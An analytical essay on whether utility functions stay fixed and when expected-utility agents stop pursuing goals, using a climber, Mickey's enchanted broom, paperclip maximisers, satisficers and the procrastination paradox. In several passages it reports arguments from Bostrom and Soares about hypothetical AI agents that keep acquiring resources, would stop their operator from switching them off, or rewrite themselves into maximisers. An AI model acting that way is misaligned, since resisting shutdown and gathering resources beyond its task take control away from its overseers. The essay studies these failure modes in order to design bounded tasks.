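An action that raises the climber's chance of reaching the summit is worth the increase in that chance, multiplied by the gap in utility between a life in which she reaches the summit and one in which she doesn't, minus any utility she loses by acting. If the gap is 10, an attempt that raises the chance by 0.2 is worth 2 before subtracting that loss. She may stay at home because she can't raise the chance, because she can't raise it enough to make up for the loss, or because the gap has disappeared. We can find out which by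 asking what she would do if she learned that she hadn't succeeded after all, or if someone removed whatever was in her way.

| Her goal | Why she stays at home | What would make her set out |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Her chance of having reached the summit is already 1 | A photograph showing that she stopped at a false summit |
| Impossible | Nothing she does can raise the chance above 0 | News that the summit survived the eruption |
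| Dormant | An attempt now would cost more than it is worth | A healed ankle or better weather |
| Dropped | She values both kinds of life equally | Neither new evidence nor an easier route |

If the photograph lowers her probability of having reached the summit from 1 to 0, and she thinks another attempt would have a 0.3 chance of success, that attempt is worth 3 before costs. But if she stopped caring about the summit after she thought she had reached it, the photograph makes no difference to her.

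The test can mislead if more than one thing has changed. If a woman learns at seventy that she stopped at a false summit at twenty-five, her hips may keep her from setting out again, even though the news upsets her very much. We would have to remove this obstacle, perhaps by asking whether she would take a safe and free helicopter ride to the top. But if she wanted to get there on foot, we could instead ask which summit she hopes the photograph shows. She gives up nothing by answering, so neither her hips nor her other plans should affect what she says.

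A robot's design can also make it hard to tell what it values. If it follows Cohen and Levesque's rule, it has to choose a lost goal again before it will pursue it. So if the robot stays where it is after learning the truth, its owner should have it choose again between trying and not trying before concluding that it no longer values the summit.

The test can't show whether a change in what someone wants is a change in her utility function. The climber who visited the hypnotist would have no interest in the photograph or the helicopter, even though her utility function had always included a score for losing the desire. We know it did only because we specified the function before she met the hypnotist. If we could add such a clause afterwards, we could make the same claim about anyone who ever lost interest in something.

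### Cups until 2025, then paperclips

The online discussion *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes an imaginary machine whose terminal goal is to make cups, and which knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to making paperclips. One commenter suggested that the machine could be said to have a single unchanging goal: "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". The commenter compared this to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue after that. Someone who follows the order switches colours but never changes goals. The commenter added that every goal can be thought of as unchanging at a high enough level, though how we describe a machine makes no difference to what it does.

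However, the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. Suppose that on the last day of December the machine can either make ten more cups or prepare a factory that will make a thousand extra paperclips in January. A machine with the single goal, which values each January paperclip as much as each December cup, prepares the factory. A machine that values only cups makes the ten cups, even though it knows it will regret this tomorrow. It would also try to prevent the change of goal if it could do so with little effort. Another commenter similarly said that a machine with a consistent preference could work out how many cups a paperclip was worth, whereas one that saw its later self as a different agent would sacrifice paperclip production to make cups. From January onwards, both machines make paperclips.

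But a defender of stability could still fit a utility function to the machine that makes the ten cups. The function could assign 1 to any history in which the machine ignores paperclips until midnight and makes them afterwards, and 0 to every other history. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, used this kind of construction to argue that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself imply pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his argument with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation.

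In the same way, we could give the climber a function that ranks highest the history in which she trains until August, loses interest and takes up the cello. If we can choose any function that fits an agent's behavior, her utility function has never changed, and neither has anyone else's. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between having coherent preferences and pursuing goals. The argument is a serious problem for the claim that utility functions stay fixed, because it makes that claim true of every possible agent and therefore uninformative about any of them.

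### What would make stability a real claim?

We could try to rule out these functions by requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent cares only about where it is, it has spent $150 to end up where it started, but if it cares about histories, it may value the round trip itself.

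Ngo argues that restricting utility functions to states would exclude reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just play the last note while falsely believing he played the rest. The climber's goal of having once stood on the summit is similar, since all traces of her ascent may disappear. Vaezipoor and colleagues could use states only because they added the remaining goal to each state, which includes the relevant part of the history.

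Ngo adds that even a restriction to states wouldn't be enough, because the traveller is slightly older and perhaps sunburnt when she returns, so she is never in exactly the same state. He later wrote that he stood by his broad argument but was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherent behaviour, one for states and one for histories, were useful.

A better requirement is that we fix the function in advance. In June, we could ask the climber to choose between gambles over complete histories, including some in which she loses interest in August. If she would give something up to avoid losing interest, she ranks those histories low. If she ranks them higher in September, after losing interest, her utility function has changed. The function we invented to fit her whole life doesn't show otherwise, because it gives the wrong ranking for June. The hypnotised climber's function meets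 the requirement, because both before and after the session she would have given losing the desire the same score.

The rules of rational preference don't guarantee that an agent will pass this test. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to preferences at a single time, and Ngo points out that no theorem of this kind requires an agent to keep the same utility function. An agent could satisfy every condition in June and again in September with a different function each time. We need a separate argument, such as the one for goal preservation, to show that a rational agent would keep its function.

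We also have to decide what counts as the same outcome. Otherwise, the defender can say that the climber values histories in which in June she pays to keep her interest and in September she is glad to have lost it, which makes her answers to our questions part of what she wants. Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later. The outcomes differ slightly, because in one of them she remembers having refused, but we would normally call her choices inconsistent because we assume the memory doesn't matter to her. No theorem tells us which differences an agent may care about, so we have to make that judgment ourselves.

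A stable utility function can depend on when an event happens, but it shouldn't depend on when the agent evaluates that event. The architect may have thought at twenty-five that work was worth more at thirty than at seventy, and she can keep that preference all her life. But suppose that at twenty-five she cared a great deal whether she designed buildings at thirty, and at seventy she doesn't care at all whether she did. She is evaluating the same event differently, and we shouldn't be able to call her utility function stable just by including her age at the time of evaluation in it. Under this rule, the machine has a stable goal if in December it already values the paperclips it will make in January, and in January it still values the cups it made in December.

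Simplicity is a weaker requirement. It counts against the twitching creature's function, which we can specify only by listing everything the creature would do, and which therefore predicts nothing we didn't already know. "Reach the summit at least once" is short and predicts what the climber will do in many situations she hasn't met yet. But "cups until 2025, then paperclips" is also short. And how short a description is depends on our vocabulary, since anyone with the word "grue" can ask for grue cups as briefly as for green ones. Simplicity can help us choose between functions that fit someone's choices equally well, but to learn whether she had the one we choose all along, we need to know what she preferred earlier.

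In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as the same from year to year and from person to person, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. They used "prices" broadly, to include the time and skill it takes to get something out of an activity. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music often want to hear more of it. Stigler and Becker suggested that these people have become better at appreciating music, so each hour of listening gives them more of what they always wanted. The climber who plays the cello more each year may have improved in the same way, without coming to care more about music.

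Like a utility function over histories, this account explains a change in a person's behaviour by what has happened to her, not by a change in what she values. Stigler and Becker add that when her behaviour changes, her income, the prices she faces or her skills should have changed too. They accepted that logic can't prove tastes are stable, but defended the assumption because it helps economists find explanations they would miss if they could attribute any puzzling behaviour to a change of taste. Some of these explanations are hard to check, because nobody can directly measure how good a person is at appreciating music. Stigler and Becker also make a stronger claim than the one at issue here, which is that tastes differ little between people. The climber's utility function could stay fixed all her life without resembling anyone else's.

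In the architect's case, they would look at what she would gain and lose by working at seventy. She has less energy than she used to, a pension she can live on, and fewer years in which to use any new skill. These changes may explain why she doesn't want to work. But if she would have minded at twenty-five which of the two hospital files was hers, they can't explain why she no longer would, because she wouldn't have to give up anything for either file.

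## Does an agent that maximises expected utility ever treat its goal as finished?

The climber takes up the cello after her ascent because she is certain she reached the summit. If she thought there was even a small chance she had stopped at a false summit, her old goal would still give her some reason to go back. People usually ignore doubts like this. An agent that always chose the option with the highest expected utility might not, and some writers on AI safety have argued that it might never stop working on even a modest goal.

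### A million paperclips and a full cauldron

The paperclip maximiser can't finish because its goal has no upper limit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not solve this. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make at least a million paperclips, and it has made them. Its only evidence of this comes from its sensors and memory, which could be wrong, so a sensible Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, would never give failure a probability of exactly zero. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, anything that makes failure slightly less likely has a higher expected utility than halting.

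The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the machine should go on making paperclips. This makes sense if the order was for at least a million. If it was for exactly a million, an extra paperclip could spoil the result, so the machine would do better to recount. But recounting soon stops helping if the same faulty camera does every count. The machine then has to look for other kinds of mistake, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to work out whether it has failed in some obscure way. The computer would need a lot of material, which is why he thinks even a limited goal could be dangerous.

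Danaher doesn't know what to make of such remote possibilities, but his doubt is about how much we should worry. We can still ask what maximising expected utility would recommend, even if no one ever builds such a machine.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a more familiar example in a 2017 talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares imagines that Mickey wrote a program for the broom, in which a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. The broom therefore scores no higher for overfilling the cauldron.

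Soares sees two mistakes in the program. Mickey left out other things he cares about, such as a dry floor, and he told the broom to maximise its *expected* score. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become slightly more sure, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom would also have a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off if it expected this to make a full cauldron less likely.

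A robot that followed Cohen and Levesque's rule would put the bucket down as soon as it believed the cauldron was full. The broom only assigns a probability to the cauldron being full, and its program doesn't specify how high that probability must be for it to stop.

### What another check is worth

Suppose that after the broom fills the cauldron there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't really full. The broom can check for a fault and top up the water if it finds one. Each check repairs nine faults in ten, so the first cuts the chance of failure to 0.1 per cent and the second to 0.01 per cent.

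The first check raises the broom's expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The second raises it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. Each later check adds a tenth as much as the one before.

If checking doesn't reduce utility, the broom keeps checking for ever, because the gain is always more than zero. All the checks together could never add more than 0.01. If each check reduces utility by 0.001, the first is worth 0.009 − 0.001 = 0.008, but the second is worth 0.0009 − 0.001 = −0.0001, so the broom checks once and stops.

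A much smaller penalty would also stop the broom. If each check reduced its utility by only 0.000001, it would make four checks and skip the fifth, just three more checks than with a penalty a thousand times larger. Bostrom's and Soares's arguments therefore hold only if the agent assigns no penalty, or almost none, to further effort.

The broom's checks were valuable only because it could add water if the cauldron wasn't full. If it could look but not add water, looking would be worth nothing, since the cauldron would be just as full afterwards. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, overlooks this. It describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and claims that once the agent seems to have made them, becoming more certain of this is always more valuable than doing nothing. But the agent's goal is to have made ten paperclips, not to be certain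 that it has, so more certainty is valuable only if it can help the agent correct a shortfall.

Training takes time that the climber could spend on her other interests. As before, suppose that the summit is worth 10 to her, that a season of training would raise her chance of reaching it by 0.2 if she hasn't been there yet, and that a season on the cello is worth 0.5. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she stopped at a false summit, more training is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.02. So she plays the cello, and would go back to training only if that chance rose above 25 per cent. She treats her goal as finished for practical purposes, although her utility function doesn't specify when a goal is finished.

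An agent that maximises expected utility moves on from a goal it has almost certainly achieved only while other work would raise its expected utility more. Suppose a machine has three goals, to fill a cauldron, sweep a floor and light a fire, and it has almost certainly achieved all three. If effort doesn't lower its utility, it will keep checking on each of them in turn, because nothing else can raise its expected utility.

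### Deadlines, second attempts and upkeep

Mickey could have asked for the cauldron to be full at noon. At one o'clock the broom might still be unsure whether the cauldron had been full at noon, but pouring more water can't change that. Whatever the broom does, its chance of having succeeded stays the same, so it has no reason to check, even if checking takes no effort.

The broom can still spend the whole morning checking before the noon deadline. To stop at noon, it also has to know that noon has passed. If it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its clock is fast and it still has time, a check that would gain 0.009 before noon is worth 0.000009. If there is no penalty for effort, that is enough to keep it working. Even an accurate clock wouldn't quite be enough to stop an agent that never gives any empirical hypothesis a probability of zero, because it couldn't completely rule out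 influencing the past. In practice, a deadline combined with a tiny penalty for effort would stop the broom.

Suppose Mickey wants the cauldron filled at least once, at any time. The broom can always empty it and fill it again, in case it failed the first time. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that two attempts both fail is 0.01 per cent. A repeat helps less if both attempts could fail for the same reason, for instance because the broom is filling the wrong cauldron. Asking for the job "as soon as possible" gives the broom a reason to hurry, but it still has a reason to repeat the job, because if the first attempt failed, a late success is better than none.

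If Mickey wants the cauldron kept full, the broom has to keep watch even when it is certain that the cauldron is full now, because the water can evaporate and the cauldron can crack.

Soares's worry about leaks applies more to this maintenance goal than to the goal of filling the cauldron once, because a broom that only had to fill it once has succeeded even if the cauldron later drains through a crack. The order "fill the cauldron" could mean any of the three goals, so someone who thinks he has given the broom an achievement goal may have given it a maintenance goal.

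### When nothing is left to gain

Suppose the broom's only goal was to fill the cauldron once, and it is completely certain that it has succeeded, perhaps because its programmers made it treat one sensor reading as conclusive. Every history still open to it then has a utility of 1, so it is indifferent between halting, sweeping the floor, pouring more water and burning down the workshop.

When every option, including halting, has an expected utility of 1, the agent has no reason to prefer halting to anything else. What it does then depends on how its program breaks ties. If the program keeps doing the same thing until another option scores higher, a broom that was pouring water will go on pouring. If the program picks at random among the best options, the broom might do anything. It reliably stops only if the programmers made halting the default.

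A person with nothing left to gain would probably get bored and do something else. Soares points out that we could write a program that keeps searching for better actions and never gets bored.

Small changes also break exact ties. If the broom thinks there is a one in a billion chance that it failed, and effort doesn't lower its utility, it prefers to check again. A slight dislike of effort breaks the tie the other way, so the broom rests, as the climber would.

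### Putting a price on effort

The simplest remedy is therefore to penalise effort, but the designers have to choose the right penalties. If they penalise the broom only for its own trips to the well, it can build a second broom to do the checking. If they penalise energy use, it may find a low-energy way to flood the workshop. Bostrom allows that an agent might stop if its final goal penalised plans with very wide effects on the world. To write such a goal, its designers would have to define which effects count, including those of any machines the agent builds.

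### Accepting what is good enough

Designers could instead build an agent that *satisfices*, which means it accepts any option that is good enough without looking for the best one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* compares maximising and satisficing using a goal that has utility 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximiser might turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars, because this makes it slightly more likely that at least one car is pink. A satisficer could accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, and painting one car would probably be enough.

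However, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of producing a pink car also passes the 0.95 test, so the rule allows moderate plans without excluding extreme ones. Danaher reports a similar reply from Bostrom, who says there is no guarantee that a machine that needs only a 95 per cent chance of success would choose a method people find natural.

The threshold still makes some difference. If there is a 0.99 chance that the cauldron is full, a maximising broom that loses no utility by working has a reason to continue, whereas a satisficing broom with a threshold of 0.95 may halt or continue. The satisficing broom's programmers again have to specify which.

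Stuart Armstrong identified a further problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. A maximiser with the same utility function would achieve at least as much expected utility, because it always chooses the option with the most. So if some plan is good enough for the satisficer, becoming a maximiser and choosing a plan afterwards is normally good enough too. Rewriting itself may also be easier than working out the plan, so the satisficer may well find that option first.

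Armstrong's title is a little stronger than his argument. One reader asked why a satisficer would bother becoming a maximiser if it was already doing well enough, and the reply was that it wouldn't need to. A satisficer above its threshold is indifferent to becoming a maximiser, and has a reason to change only if it would otherwise fall short.

A reader called BruceyB described a case like that. Sally is content with any option that gives her an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. She goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she declines. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which isn't enough. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which is enough, so she rewrites herself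 as a maximiser.

Other readers replied that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a complete strategy beforehand and stick to it. She could decide before the toss to refuse the 9. She would then act like a maximiser in this game, but if several strategies in another game gave her at least 9, she could still pick any of them.

Another objection is that Armstrong's satisficer, which needs an *expected* 9 paperclips, would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, although the agent will almost certainly get none. A reader proposed counting at most 9 paperclips in any outcome and then maximising the expected count. The gamble is then worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent would much rather make 9 paperclips. It also has a reason not to turn into an agent that values unlimited paperclips, since that agent would take the gamble. But it is still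 a maximiser with a limited goal, like the broom, so if effort is free it will keep recounting its 9 paperclips.

Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever would be worse. As someone pointed out in the same discussion, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its estimate, whatever happened to the paperclips.

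The more recent *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make an expected value equal to a target. If the target is a 0.95 chance of a pink car, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance doesn't qualify, so the agent gains nothing by raising the chance above 0.95. A destructive plan with a 0.95 chance of success would still qualify, so the designers would also have to restrict how the agent may reach the target.

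### Tasks with limits

Mickey wanted the broom to do a small job. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is clearly not a task. Filling the cauldron isn't one either, despite appearances, if the broom maximises expected utility and effort doesn't reduce that utility, because more effort always makes success a little more likely.

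Mickey could turn the goal into a task by asking for a 95 per cent chance that this cauldron is full at noon, and by forbidding the broom to use more than thirty buckets or to change anything outside the workshop. The deadline sets when the job ends, the threshold removes the reason to spend the morning checking, and the other limits exclude some extreme plans that would pass the threshold. Mickey should also make halting the default, because after noon the goal gives the broom no reason to prefer stopping to pouring.

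The broom's parts and helpers may keep working after its own task is done. Soares warns that a system with a limited overall task can contain processes with open-ended objectives, such as one that tries to use as little memory as possible. Similarly, a reader of Armstrong's post argued that an easy way to satisfice is often to build a machine that gathers resources without limit, and that this machine may keep gathering them after its maker has met its goal.

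If Mickey got all this right, the broom could fill the cauldron and then stand in a corner for the rest of its existence. Its values wouldn't change when it stopped, because the limits were part of its design from the start.

### An agent that never starts

The lack of a deadline can also keep an agent from starting. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait until the next step, when it faces the same choice.

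When the agent considers waiting, it reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that it can safely wait again because the button will be pressed later anyway. The goal will be met either way, so it needn't press the button now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do their work later.

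An agent that is indifferent to when it achieves its goal may put it off. Pressing the button now is worth 1, and so is pressing it later. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent may take any action it can prove to be at least as good as its default, which here is to press now, so it may wait if it can prove that it will press later. It still has its goal, since it would press the button if we told it this was its last chance.

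The agent's mistake is to trust its later self too much. It acts on formal proofs, so to rely on its later self it must assume that whatever its later self proves is true. If both use the same formal theory, that theory must include the principle that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if a theory can prove "if this statement is provable in the theory, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. A theory that includes the principle can therefore prove any statement, including that the button will be pressed.

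An agent that uses ZFC, the standard theory of sets, avoids the paradox. Assuming ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent can't justify waiting and presses the button. But for the same reason, the agent can't justify even a harmless change to its own program if the new version would rely on the same kind of proof. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent that trusts its successors enough to improve itself, but not so much that it leaves everything to them.

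Each version of the agent could use a slightly weaker theory than the version before, but an agent that starts at level seven can then rewrite itself only seven times. Another option is an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's technical note from a 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such a series. If every theory in it includes ordinary arithmetic, all of them have only "nonstandard" models. This means they can be true only of number systems that contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system, "the agent presses the button at step n, for some n" can be true even though the agent doesn't press it at step 1, step 2 or any other step that will arrive.

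An endless series of theories can work if each one proves the next correct only about a simpler kind of statement, one asserting that something checkable holds at every step. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that, up to any given time, the AI does not destroy the world. A maintenance goal has this form, but the button goal has the form "at some step, p", so these proofs don't cover it.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the method can be extended to goals that lose value over time. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of pressing the button by a tenth. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses now. This stops the procrastination, but it also replaces the original goal, under which it didn't matter when the button was pressed.

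We can get the agent to act without giving it a preference for speed. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that the button will jam, waiting one step lowers its expected utility by at least 0.01. If there is a last step, the agent can't leave the job to a later self, so it presses the button then, and its earlier selves were right to rely on it. The paradox arises only if the future is endless and delay doesn't lower expected utility. Those conditions are unrealistic, but the paradox doesn't depend entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has almost the same problem.

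An agent can also prefer to delay. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that always does better by waiting a little longer to tap its reservoir. If it believes it has unlimited time, it never taps the reservoir and keeps giving up utility to maintain it. Unlike the agent with the button, which could have done as well as possible by pressing it immediately, this agent has no best time to act, because waiting another day would always be better.

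People have a blunter way to stop putting things off, by telling themselves that if they don't wash the dishes now, they never will. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* shows that this assumption can resolve the paradox for a computer that has to send one bit, a 0 or a 1, to another computer when messages may get lost. The sender skips a turn only if it believes that the receiver would eventually learn the bit anyway. It assumes that if it doesn't send the bit now, it never will, so it sends it at once. But for all it knows, that message was lost, so the same reasoning applies in every later round and it keeps sending the bit for ever.

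## What does a fixed utility function recommend when the goal looks impossible?

An agent that is never quite sure it has failed may keep trying forever, just as a broom that is never quite sure it has filled the cauldron may keep checking, because there may always be one more thing to try. People usually give up long before they are sure. Whether an agent with a fixed utility function would do the same depends on why the goal looks impossible and on what else the agent wants.

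### Four kinds of impossibility

A goal may be impossible because it contradicts itself, as when a climber wants to stand alone on the summit beside her brother. It may be physically impossible, like flying to the summit by flapping her arms. It may have become impossible, because she wanted to make the first ascent and a rival has already made it. Or the thing she wants may not exist, because the peak she hopes to climb was put on the map by mistake.

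A utility function can represent a preference for flying, or for having been first, by giving higher numbers to histories in which these things happen, even if the agent is certain that the actual history isn't one of them. It can't do this for the self-contradictory goal, because there are no such histories. If that were the climber's only goal, every history would have the same utility and she would have no preferences. A climber who values solitude at 5 and her brother's company at 5 still has preferences she can act on. She can't have both at once, but she can have either, and she prefers either to sharing the summit with a stranger.

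Contradictions can be hard to spot. For over two thousand years people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, until Lindemann's work in 1882 showed that nobody could. Someone who tried in 1800 might have bet on success, although it was logically impossible. Expected utility theory normally assumes that agents know all logical truths, so it doesn't cover her case.

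Philosophers also use "impossible" more loosely. In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri report that Thalberg applied it to things we have no technical means of doing, such as curing a disease that present medicine can't cure. Anscombe discussed a prisoner who is as certain as possible that he will break under torture. Success may still happen in both cases, because medicine may improve and the prisoner may be wrong about himself.

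### One goal and a tiny chance

Suppose the climber cares only about reaching the summit, which has utility 1, while failure has utility 0. After a rockfall, she thinks that devoting her whole life to the mountain would give her a one-in-a-billion chance of success, devoting half her life to it would give her half that chance, and staying at home would give her none. Each option's expected utility equals its chance of success, so she should devote her whole life to the mountain.

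The small size of these numbers doesn't affect her choices. If we multiply every utility by a billion, the options score 1, 0.5 and 0, and she still makes the same choices. She will act on any chance, however small, because she has no other use for her time. If she had a second goal of avoiding years of misery, she might stay at home.

In decision theory, her reason to pursue a goal depends on how much she can change her chance of achieving it. Suppose the one-in-a-billion chance is that a passing helicopter will take her to the top, whether or not she trains. Then she has no reason to train, and she would still have none if the helicopter had a 50 per cent chance of coming.

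If her chance is exactly zero whatever she does, every option has an expected utility of 0. What she does then depends on how she breaks ties, as it did for the broom that was certain of success. She still ranks histories with the summit above histories without it.

But an event with probability zero can still happen. If a dart with an infinitely fine point lands at random on a board, it has to land somewhere, even though the probability that it hits any particular point is zero. Suppose someone offers the climber a free ticket that will get her to the summit if the dart hits the exact centre. The ticket has an expected utility of 0, the same as having no ticket, so she should be indifferent. Yet the ticket can't make her worse off and might get her to the top.

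Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that standard versions of expected utility theory violate dominance in cases like this. Dominance is the principle that an option is better if it could turn out better and couldn't turn out worse. The climber can't fix this just by preferring the ticket to no ticket, because she would then violate continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If she ranks the summit first, the ticket second and no ticket last, continuity requires that some gamble between the summit and no ticket be worse for her than the ticket. But any such gamble gives her a positive chance of the summit, so it is better than the ticket. An agent that obeys their conditions therefore has to treat this long shot as if it were impossible.

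### A second goal

Suppose the climber also wants to learn the cello suite. As before, the summit is worth 10 to her. She trains because a season of training is normally worth 2 and a season of cello practice only 0.5. She should switch to the cello when a season of training would raise her chance of reaching the summit by less than 0.05, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

After the rockfall, a season of training would raise her chance of reaching the summit by only 0.01, which is worth 0.1, so she plays the cello instead. Three years later, other climbers open a new route. A season of training would now raise her chance by 0.08, which is worth 0.8, so she goes back to training. Reaching the summit was worth 10 to her throughout, so her goal was dormant, not gone, while she played the cello.

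When she switches depends on how much the two goals matter relative to each other. If a season with the cello were worth only 0.005, she would keep training until a season added less than 0.0005 to her chance. An agent that maximises expected utility stops pursuing a goal when another option has higher expected utility, and has no general standard for when a goal is hopeless.

She also has a reason to follow news about the mountain. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone will open a route that makes a season of training worth 2 again. If she heard about it, she could gain 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 by switching back, so the news is worth 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 a year to her. That may be enough reason to read the route reports. A climber who had dropped the goal would not have this reason, though she might still read them for enjoyment.

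If a rival has already made the first ascent, the climber has much less to look out for, but might still take an interest in a rumour that the rival faked his photographs.

### May a rational agent ignore very small chances?

The climber turned to the cello after the rockfall because the summit was worth only twenty times as much to her as a season of practice. If it were worth a trillion times as much, she would have to go on training even if a season of it added only one in a billion to her chance of reaching the summit. Many people think rationality can't require this.

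In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that is certain to save one life with a charity that has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation. If we maximise the expected number of lives saved, we should let one person die to support a charity that will almost certainly save no one.

The alternatives also have unattractive consequences. In an example from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives you a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one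 chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must go wrong in some cases like this. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. A *timid* theory sometimes lets you refuse to make the prize arbitrarily larger if doing so would slightly lower your chance of winning it. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

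A reckless agent will pursue any chance, however small, if success would be good enough, while a timid agent may stop pursuing a goal when the chance gets too small. The most natural way to be timid is to have a utility function with an upper limit. If no history could be more than 1,000 units better for the climber than staying at home, she should never give up a season with the cello, worth 0.5 units, for a chance smaller than 1 in 2,000, whatever the goal. Kosonen notes that the standard conditions of expected utility theory imply that utility has a limit, so an agent that obeys all of them is timid in this sense.

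The climber whose only goal is the summit still devotes her life to a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching it, even though her utility can't go above 1. An upper limit restricts how much a hopeless goal can outweigh other goals, but she has no other goals.

Beckstead and Thomas object to such limits because the limits make the value of what we do depend on things we can't affect. If the world were already close to the limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would have only trivial value. It would be strange if we could reach that conclusion by learning that wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. I find no equally strange result for personal ambitions.

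 A climber with forty great ascents behind her may reasonably risk less for the forty-first.

Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends it, arguing that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. If the climber ignores any chance below one in a million, she will choose the cello over a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the summit, however much she values the summit. If she cares only about the summit, all her options tie, and she has no reason to try.

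However, *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that whether a chance is small enough to ignore can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the climber has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the summit within the next 10,000 days, spread evenly over those days. Her chance on any particular day is then one in ten million. If she considers each day separately, she ignores every one of these chances and gives up, but if she considers the days together, she carries on.

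Beckstead and Thomas describe a version they call tail discounting, which avoids this problem. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at each end, up to a small total probability. It compares its options by the remaining outcomes and uses the extremes only to break ties. If reaching the summit is equally good on any day, the chances for each day are now added together. A one-in-a-billion chance of the summit falls among the extremes, so the climber prefers any worthwhile season with the cello. But if the climber cares only about the summit, the options tie on the remaining outcomes, and the extremes break the tie in favour of trying.

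This is close to a policy many people would think sensible, pursuing a hopeless goal only if there is nothing better to do, but Beckstead and Thomas consider it an implausibly extreme form of timidity. A large enough prize can outweigh the cello if the chance of winning it is just above the threshold, but no prize can if the chance is just below.

Agents who ignore small chances also tend to violate a condition called independence. If the climber prefers the summit to staying at home, independence requires her to prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of the summit to the same chance of staying at home, when the two gambles are otherwise alike. If she ignores such small chances, she is indifferent between the two gambles. Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of choices that leaves them with a sure loss, because they violate independence,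 and considers this a difficult challenge for them.

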